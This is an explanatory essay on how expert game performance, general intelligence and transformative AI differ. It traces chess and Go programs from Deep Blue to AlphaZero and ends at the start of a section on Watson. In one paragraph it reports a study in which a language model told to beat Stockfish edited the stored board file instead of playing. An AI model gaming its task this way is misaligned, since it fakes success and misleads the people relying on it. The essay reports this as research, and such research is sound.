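# General intelligence, expert game performance and transformative scientific capability in AI

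## What the three claims say, and what superintelligence adds

People who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) make three claims about what it can do. The first is expert performance, which means that a system does a bounded task, with fixed rules or checkable answers, at least as well as skilled people. The second is generality, which means that one system can handle a wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike those it has encountered before. The third and largest claim is that AI can do enough science and development to transform the economy. Chess programs achieved expert performance decades ago. People dispute whether any system has achieved either of the other two, partly because they keep offering evidence for one claim as if it settled another.

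Exams show how this happens. Developers often report their models' scores on the SAT or the bar exam, using the exams as benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). A law graduate who passes the bar can usually also read an unfamiliar contract and notice that a client is leaving something out. The examiners need not test all of these abilities because they tend to occur together in people, but they may not in a machine. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, a machine with a given score will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score can do. A publicist who moves from a record score on science questions to the prospect of cured diseases assumes that a system which answers set questions can also handle open ones, and overlooks the drug trials that would still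 be needed.

### What each claim measures

Testing for expert performance requires a task, a scoring rule and skilled people for comparison, as in a chess match. A narrow system, which is built or trained for a single task or a family of closely related tasks, can do as well on such a test as any other system.

Generality is harder to measure, because the tester has to know what the system has already seen. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. Transfer, which means succeeding at a new task by using what was learned on another, would be better evidence, and Chollet's ARC puzzles are an attempt to test for something like it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in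 people, because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict (young children learn fast and plan badly). Even if she is right, testers can still count how many unfamiliar tasks a system handles.

The evidence for an AI system's effect lies in medicines that reach patients, findings that other scientists build on, and output, because no laboratory test can establish it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, therefore separates terms for a system's form from terms for its impact on society. People seldom make this distinction in everyday usage.

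### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that performs at about human level or above on most cognitive tasks. According to Mitchell, the term caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought that projects such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had narrowed their field to single tasks. They adopted the term because they wanted more than expert performance at one task.

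"Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, is the best-known attempt to put skill and range on one chart. Its grid has performance in the rows and scope in two columns. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Above the lowest AI level, the levels are defined by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's written English is compared only with that of people fluent in English. To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks.

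| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson, Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
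| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (the authors call this cell "artificial superintelligence") |

The game programs fill the upper part of the narrow column. AlphaGo played Go, Stockfish plays chess, and AlphaZero mastered several board games by playing against itself. Watson, IBM's quiz-show system, sits two levels below Deep Blue. The chatbots are in the other column, on the lowest AI row. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that ChatGPT and its rivals were competent at some things, such as short essays and simple coding, but only "emerging" at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. ChatGPT had more range than AlphaZero but less skill, so neither is ahead of the other on this chart.

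*Levels of AGI* calls these placements approximate, and at least one looks doubtful by the paper's own rule. It rates the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but under the rule the comparison should be with people who *can* draw. The paper also doesn't specify which tasks make up the general column or what share of them a system must pass. It suggests a very high share, though probably less than 100%, and proposes no benchmark. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that with two columns a system can only be narrow or general, and they proposed five degrees of generality instead. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), contains a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities but acknowledges that existing tests neither cover the breadth of human cognition nor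 compare machines with people robustly. The general column therefore still lacked an agreed test two and a half years after the grid was published.

The grid deliberately leaves out a system's effect on the world. One of the paper's six principles is to judge a system by its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since laws, social attitudes or safety worries may keep a capable system out of use. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it means that a system's position on the grid doesn't establish anything about its economic effect. The paper also forecasts that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change", though the thresholds don't support this.

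### Transformative AI and PASTA

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not depend on how the system works or whether it resembles a human mind.

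Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a longer definition that AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at a cost in the same range as human labour.
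- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI could take over half of the world's wage work without causing an industrial revolution, though he thought that unlikely.

Economic growth gives one scale for a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of that size would mean an economy that doubles about every two weeks. Karnofsky's definition specifies no growth rate, which leaves room for almost any forecast between "a very big deal" and "doubling every two weeks". Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone,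 in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found it far from obvious what it would take for AI to cause change on that scale. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* narrowed the idea to the route he cared about most, which he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection of systems that are each fairly limited alone. Karnofsky pictured some AIs writing papers, others checking them for errors or designing manufacturing processes, and "manager" AIs assigning the work. He introduced the term partly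 to avoid arguments about AGI, because he thought something narrower would be enough to change the century.

The word "all" matters in this definition because, although computers already help with research, people still do some of the steps, and the supply of people grows slowly. Those steps limit the speed of the whole process, however fast the others become. Karnofsky argued that once AI can do these steps too, a loop can form in which AI systems have ideas, some of the ideas yield more or better AI systems, and these have further ideas. Automating 90% of the steps may give less than 90% of that result, because the remaining 10% may limit the overall speed. He did not specify how large the speed-up has to be. The definition also leaves unclear whether a laboratory experiment that takes six months counts as a human activity or as a limit that would remain.

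### Superintelligence

Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, requires more than any of these three claims. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that is far cleverer than even the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to social skills and wisdom. Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Karnofsky quotes, describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

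The definition requires a system to outperform humans in many domains and to do so greatly. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks explained in a lecture that the domains have to be many because computers have long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess (Wilks, 2019). Without that condition, a pocket calculator would qualify. "Greatly" excludes systems that are only slightly better than humans. Morris and colleagues don't require a large margin, and use "artificial superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms every human by any amount. AI Futures, a forecasting group, requires the gap between the system and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than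 one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Superintelligence thus adds a margin over the best experts and requires it in nearly every field. Bostrom's definition does not require any effect on the world, so a superintelligence that its owners kept switched off would satisfy it without transforming anything. People expect an enormous effect because of a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Bostrom quotes. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That may be right, but it is a separate argument with its own premises, and it does not support expecting such an effect from a system just because it is called superintelligent, as systems in company plans and government orders now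 are.

### Why one claim does not settle another

AlphaFold, on the narrow side of the grid, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use it widely, though it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Karnofsky's definition leaves room for systems like this, which might speed up a few very important areas of science and remain limited everywhere else.

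The reverse case is a system that matches the median accountant, translator, paralegal and most other desk workers, but needs a week and ten times a salary to do what any of them does in a day. It is Competent AGI by the grid's thresholds, but it fails Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages because of the condition on cost, and few firms would buy it. Cost is only one obstacle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), draw on research into general-purpose technologies to note that range alone does not change a society. The technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions. A clumsy interface can also limit how well a system performs. Morris and colleagues thought that Dall-E 2, though Expert in principle, might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts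 that produced its best results.

The three claims are partly connected. Generality always means range at some level of skill, which is why Morris and colleagues disagreed with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because of their breadth. One claim can also be evidence for another. Karnofsky expected AI broad enough to do most jobs to far surpass people in some domains, which would make a transformation more likely. But moving from one claim to another takes a further argument, which a test score does not provide.

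### Uneven capability, and whether "AGI" is still useful

In people, and in most older pictures of machine progress, abilities rise more or less together. AI systems are more uneven, or "jagged", as many writers call it. They are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier. Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988, is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. With language models, the unevenness now appears within a single system.

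Benjamin Todd's 2026 article *Do we already have AGI?* rated systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at coding tasks of several hours. It rated them worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while somebody tries to scam them. It also cites a 2025 scheme by Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others that compares AI with people on ten cognitive abilities, with 100% as the human level. GPT-5 scored 57% overall. It was near human level in writing and mathematics but far below it in memory. Individual items on such lists go out of date quickly, and the average hides the unevenness, since a system that is mediocre at everything could also score 57%.

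Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that the term AGI is no longer useful, comparing it to a cloud that serves as a landmark only from a distance. Definitions differ on whether a system must match people or exceed them, whether it must do so on all tasks or most, and whether what matters is economic value or the ability to learn. Toner says these differences used to seem harmless, because an AI that advanced smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human, or from preschooler to PhD, would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. With uneven progress, it can meet one definition years before another. As evidence, she points out that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

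The main point is hard to fault, but unevenness is not the only reason the definitions would be met at different times. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing by an organisation that tests AI models, lists 100 billion dollars in profits and 10% growth in world output among current definitions. Those would lag behind the capability even if progress were perfectly smooth, because firms take time to adopt new technology.

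Toner grants that vague terms are useful when all one needs is a direction, and she thinks "superintelligence" still serves that purpose because current systems remain far from it. Todd offers a stronger defence of the rough human-level threshold. He argues that AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, as electricity and computers did while growth stayed near 2% a year. AI that can do almost everything a person can do would act more like additional workers, and growth might then speed up sharply. A government can prepare for that possibility, by funding research or rethinking its tax base, without knowing exactly when AI will meet a given definition.

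This works for planning but not for rules. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed. According to the Institute for Law & AI, chips improved so fast that officials had to move the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls grew steadily less effective. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would work even less well, because it would have no numerical threshold to adjust. Todd himself would prefer that people name the milestone they mean, such as AI that can automate AI research or do most remote work at the cost of a skilled person, and Toner agrees.

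The same preference for particulars helps with any single announcement. The table puts four questions to the example of the bar exam.

| Question | Claim it bears on | Answer for a chatbot that passes the bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| What did the test cover? | Expert performance | Legal questions that examiners set and mark |
| How new were the tasks? | Generality | Uncertain, since the training data may include similar questions |
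| Who did the rest of the work? | Generality and effect | People wrote the questions and supplied the facts; no client had to be interviewed |
| What changed outside the test? | Effect | Nothing yet; the evidence would be legal work done, with its cost and its errors |

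## Board games: from the 1958 chess forecast to AlphaZero

Chess suited early computer scientists because it has exact rules and a clear winner. Claude Shannon, in *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), argued that the game was neither trivial nor too hard to attempt, and that a match against a person would measure how well the machine reasoned. He wanted techniques that would later work on practical problems, and didn't think chess mattered in itself. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, a more technical article from the same period, Shannon wrote that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

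### The 1958 forecast

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech to the Operations Research Society of America that he had prepared with Allen Newell. It was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They forecast that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

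Chess and mathematics appeared together in the 1958 forecast because Simon and Newell thought that one theory covered both. They called a problem well-structured if it could be stated in numbers and a known procedure could solve it in reasonable time. Other problems were ill-structured, either because the goal was vague, as in deciding what makes a school good, or because nobody had a workable procedure. Chess is ill-structured only for the second reason, since its rules are clear but no computer can follow every line of play to the end. Similarly, a machine can easily check a finished proof but has far too many possible steps to try when looking for one. People handle both kinds of problem with heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out a few promising options. Simon and Newell believed that they had the beginnings of a theory of how heuristics work and that computers could run it. They expected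 machines eventually to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

Their evidence was a handful of programs. The Logic Theorist, which they had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs in symbolic logic. Other people's programs told the letter O from the letter A, designed small electric motors, played decent checkers or knew the rudiments of chess. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. In his *Letter to the Editor*, the mathematician Richard Bellman mocked a "Principle of Optimism" under which would-be prophets should never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell replied, summarising his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and addressing them one at a time.

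Bellman was right to doubt the ten-year timeline. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. *1957: When machines that think, learn, and create arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, suggests that the experts closest to an exciting advance tend to understate what remains. But the date was only part of the problem. The program that won at chess was of no use for proving theorems, so fulfilling the chess forecast brought the theorem forecast no closer.

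### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon did try to build one program for many kinds of problem. Their General Problem Solver (GPS), from the late 1950s, worked by means-ends analysis, which runs as follows:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find an important difference between them.
2. Look up an operation that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the operation applies, carry it out and return to step 1.
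4. If it doesn't apply, set up a subgoal: change the present state until it does.
5. Drop any subgoal that is no easier than the goal it is meant to serve, and try another operation.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a page on a site about theories of learning, shows the program (GPS) solving a small logic exercise. GPS had to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It first swapped the two halves to match the order in the goal. The left half then contained an "if" where the goal had an "or". GPS first tried to fix this with a rule that works only on statements already containing "or" or "and". Applying that rule would have required removing the "if", which was the original difficulty, so GPS rejected that subgoal as no easier than the one above it. A second rule turned "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q", and GPS swapped the letters to finish the proof.

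That loop is not specific to logic, and GPS also solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. For each new kind of problem, however, a person had to do much of the work by describing the states and operations, deciding which differences mattered and listing which operations reduced them. Doing this for chess is very hard because nobody can write a short table of differences between an opening position and checkmate, and because an opponent undoes one's progress. Newell and his colleagues wrote a separate chess program. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell turned increasingly to the limitations that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, and he worked on them for the rest of his career.

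### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Feng-hsiung Hsu, 1999) explains how the machine worked. Deep Blue followed a basic plan that Shannon had outlined in 1949.

A program of this type looks ahead a fixed number of moves and scores each position it reaches, usually in pawns. It then works backwards using a rule called minimax, taking the highest score at its own turns and assuming the lowest at the opponent's. Suppose move A leads to +3 or −1, depending on the reply, and move B leads to +1 or +0.5. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −1, so the program plays B, which guarantees +0.5.

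With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking twelve plies ahead (six moves by each side) produces around 3 × 10¹⁸ positions, too many to examine in a reasonable time. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of them without changing the result. In the example, a program that has already valued B at +0.5 can discard A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, because the remaining replies cannot raise A's value. If the program always examines the best move first, it needs to examine only about twice the square root of the full number, here just under four billion positions. In practice, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead.

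Deep Blue divided the search between 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed by Hsu. In a twelve-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 handled the next four, and the chips handled the last four. The chips also continued past the normal limit until captures had run out, since a score taken halfway through an exchange of queens means little. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second and followed some forcing lines to around 40 plies.

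Deep Blue's speed was not enough to beat Kasparov in their first match, in 1996. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu's team responded by making chess knowledge the first priority for the new chip and speed the second. According to slides from the Hot Chips engineering conference, the team aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books, along with extra terms for every known weakness of computers. Software could change the weight of each term. Deep Blue did not learn from Kasparov's play during the 1997 match, but its engineers did, and they adjusted the weights between games.

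Fogel, Hays and colleagues, in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, attribute the steady rise of chess programs mainly to faster hardware and software tuning, with little real progress in artificial intelligence. That explanation is too simple for Deep Blue, since Hsu reports that his team worked on chess knowledge when it could have made the system two to four times faster. But both accounts explain why so little carried over to other work. Deep Blue's chips generated only chess moves, and a tuned score for king safety is useless to a doctor or an airline. The search methods were more general, but they were decades old and other game programmers already had them. Jonathan Schaeffer, in *A Gamut of Games* (2001), listed programs that matched or beat the best people at checkers, Othello, Scrabble, backgammon and chess. Each relied on evaluation and expertise specific to its own game,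 and none could play the others' games.

### What chess skill shows in a person and in a machine

People had expected more from a champion chess program because they knew what it took for a human to become a champion. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why this inference fails for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using an ability to learn that would have worked on many other things. The person's skill is evidence of that general ability. A program can acquire the same skill without that general ability, either from engineers who write the knowledge in or from more practice than anyone could get in a lifetime. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence in a machine unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

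The argument is also a reply to an old complaint from AI researchers. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer does something clever, critics say it isn't really thinking. On Shannon's account, these critics have chosen to narrow the concept. Chollet replies that researchers who make this complaint confuse a process with its product. Deep Blue's designers showed general intelligence when they worked out how to build a chess machine, and the machine was the product.

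His claim about people is modest. Playing chess well shows that someone could learn a hard skill, but it is little evidence of whether the same person could run a hospital. The claim about machines depends on how a program acquired its skill. Deep Blue is easy to dismiss because people supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge, but a program that discovers that knowledge for itself is harder to dismiss.

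### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Deep Blue's approach did not work well for Go, which is played by placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, because Go has many more legal moves than chess and nobody had managed to write a good rule for scoring its positions. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) describes two advances that changed this. From 2006, Monte Carlo tree search replaced exhaustive lookahead with sampling, which concentrates on promising moves and skips others by design. From 2013, researchers trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) to play Atari video games from screen pixels.

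The London company DeepMind combined the two in AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. According to Plaat, Go programs had been stuck at around strong amateur level, and experts had expected even grandmaster play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who was winning. It first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself.

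AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, dropped the human games and used a single network for both jobs. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, guided by its current network.
2. It records how often the search tried each move, and who won the game.
3. It adjusts the network so that its proposals come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
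4. It plays more games with the improved network.

The loop works because search corrects some of the network's mistakes. A move the network rates highly may turn out badly several turns later, and the search will then try it less often. The network learns to make these corrections without a search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

At each position in the tree, the search picks the move with the highest value of

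Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's initial opinion of it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets the balance between the two halves. A move that the network likes gets early attention. As n grows, the second half shrinks, and the move must earn further visits through its results.

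David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues applied the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018), and called the program AlphaZero. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it was much better at choosing which positions to examine.

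AlphaZero still needed the rules so that its search could compute the position each move would produce. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), by Julian Schrittwieser, Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues, described MuZero, which learned a substitute for them. One part of its network turns observations into a list of numbers. A second part uses that list and a possible move to predict the next list and any points scored. A third proposes moves and estimates the outcome from any such list. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero never has to reconstruct the board, because it is trained only to predict what helps in choosing a move. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record across a standard collection of 57 Atari games, which it played without being given a simulator to plan with.

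| Program | What people supplied | What the program learned | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, chess knowledge and most of its weighting | Very little | Chess |
| AlphaGo | Rules, human games, some hand-made features | To propose moves and judge positions | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules | The same, from self-play alone | Go |
| AlphaZero | Rules of each game | The same | Chess, shogi, Go |
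| MuZero | The game to practise on, and the legal moves in the current position | The same, plus a model for looking ahead | Chess, shogi, Go, 57 Atari games |

### A general method without a general player

The last column of the table is easy to misread because DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of its three games and a separate MuZero network for each of its sixty. No skill transferred between games, so the network that plays chess cannot play Go, and its chess training gives it no head start in learning Go. The programs shared a learning method, which a team of people applied separately to each game.

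AlphaZero was still much easier to adapt to a new game than Deep Blue. To make Deep Blue play shogi, an engineer would have had to design new chips and consult shogi books, whereas AlphaZero needed the rules and a great deal of computing. The method also worked outside games. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game and found some that mathematicians had missed. DeepMind later built a theorem prover on similar principles. Simon and Newell's hunch that chess and mathematics had something in common therefore proved partly right some sixty years later, although the common element was a way of learning heuristics from experience rather than a way of writing them down, as theirs had been.

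In all these problems, unlike in most work, a program can try something, learn exactly how well it did, and try again with almost no time or expense. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself during training. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match that. No simulator can run 44 million trials of a new drug, and a business strategy doesn't end in a clear win or loss.

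### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an older argument over how quickly AI might improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated this since 2008, at first on the blog Overcoming Bias, as LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* recounts. Yudkowsky used "foom" for a fast, local jump in capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes him defining it as one AI becoming, within weeks or hours, so much smarter than anything else around that it quickly delivers technology that would take people decades. Hanson expected improvement to come from many companies adding many specialised parts and much accumulated knowledge.

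Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that Go had favoured his side of the debate. AlphaGo Zero had used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, yet it passed the best players after three days of self-play. One laboratory had built it on a simple design, without needing parts from many suppliers. Go programs had also gone from being no match for professionals to far beyond human level in about two years, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but he still thought that slow, piecemeal progress should have looked different.

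Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another, but argued that most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and that most of the work is managing the complexity. In his view, one more tool was therefore little evidence of how many a general system would need. He thought the complexity of the broadest capable systems would be better evidence. He considered progress slow when averaged across all kinds of task, and had estimated from past rates that human-level AI might take centuries. Others in the discussion raised the objection Yudkowsky had anticipated, that Go, unlike the real world, has fixed rules, hides nothing from the players and always ends with a winner.

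The language models that followed are the broadest systems anyone has built, so they offer the kind of evidence Hanson asked for. They support Yudkowsky on design, because a fairly simple network, trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, can translate, write software and answer legal questions without a separate module for each. An estimate of centuries looks much less plausible than it did in 2017. Products built on these models add search engines, code interpreters and other software, as Hanson would have expected, but most of their range of abilities comes from the model itself.

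The models fit badly with Yudkowsky's other main point, that accumulated human knowledge counts for little, because they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go contain everything a player needs to know, but the rules of chemistry or contract law are not available in that form. Progress also took years, and several companies stayed within months of one another.

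Self-teaching returned for problems whose answers a computer could check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a language model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers to such problems, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. The method resembled AlphaGo Zero's, and both worked because a computer could mark any number of attempts. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a large body of human text.

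People who have revisited the debate disagree about who won. The Longterm Wiki quotes one analysis that found Hanson "probably does a little better" on specific predictions. Yudkowsky has said that he came off better, but acknowledges that deep learning generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. Neither judgement settles the question of foom, which concerns what happens once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI. AlphaGo Zero provided decent evidence that a simple method can surpass centuries of human skill where practice games are easy to generate and scoring is exact, but only weak evidence about anything else.

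### KataGo and the word "superhuman"

Even at Go, "superhuman" needs qualifying. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it, using a similar mixture of network and search. The adversary trained against fixed copies of KataGo instead of itself, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

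The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat the best human players. It won by exploiting a specific mistake rather than by playing Go well. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary let KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a closed ring, then surrounded that ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late. Giving KataGo more time to search helped only somewhat. The trick was simple enough for people to copy, and in early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

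KataGo's developers began adding positions of this kind to its training. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained KataGo against a series of new adversaries, each built to beat the latest version, and the other replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but when the researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program, those adversaries won most of their games.

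Players had exploited the weaknesses of older machines in a similar way. Hsu recalls that in 1984 the chess master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, by 4–0 because he knew what computers did badly, and Kasparov did much the same to Deep Blue in 1996. People have blind spots too, but a professional who lost to the ring trick would look out for it in the next game. KataGo would lose to it again because its network doesn't change between games.

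Despite these results, KataGo will still beat a professional who plays normal Go, which is the comparison that matters to someone reviewing a game or studying an opening. But the top row of the *Levels of AGI* grid requires a system to be better than every human, and a program that lost 14 games out of 15 to an amateur doesn't literally meet that requirement. In reports about games, "superhuman" usually means better on average than the best people, against opponents who play in the usual way. A program can be superhuman in this sense and still have a weakness that makes it easy to beat repeatedly, which would matter much more if it were used for security.

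### Language models at the board

Unlike dedicated game programs, language models handle a wide range of tasks and have no special training in board games. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight of them. The models received each position as text, could not consult a chess program, and forfeited a game if they repeatedly failed to name a legal move. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost every game of its first match that way. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, who was commentating, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200, roughly that of a casual club player, whereas the chess program Stockfish is rated above 3500.

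A few months earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the video game *Pokémon Blue*. AlphaZero could not have attempted this, since the game involves reading dialogue, exploring a map and remembering errands for hours. But Gemini had help from a harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. This harness read information directly from the game and kept a map. The first complete run still took around 800 hours, while children finish the game in a few dozen.

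General systems can also do things when playing chess that AlphaZero cannot. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer and told them to win against Stockfish. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that stored the position to give Stockfish a losing position. AlphaZero can't cheat because it can only choose legal moves. The o1-preview model was much worse at chess, but it could use general knowledge about files to find another way that might count as winning.

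In February 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker and the party game Werewolf to their contests, which introduced hidden cards and players who lie. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on the site. Those ratings come from games between language models, so they don't indicate how either model would do against Stockfish or a good human player.

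## Quiz questions: Watson on Jeopardy! and Humanity's Last Exam

A quiz program has to interpret questions in ordinary language that can be about almost anything and often depend on a pun, whereas a chess program starts from an exact description of the board. After Deep Blue, IBM wanted a new contest between a machine and people, and in 2006 one of its computer scientists, David Ferrucci, proposed the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The company's own history, *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, quotes him as wanting a computer that handled natural language more effectively, but "not necessarily the same way humans do it".

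IBM also had a commercial motive. As Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues explain in *Building Watson* (2010), companies keep much of what they know in writing, and a keyword search that returns the ten most popular documents is little help to someone who needs a particular fact. IBM hoped that a machine good enough for the quiz would lead to products for medicine, customer support and other fields.

### What the quiz demands

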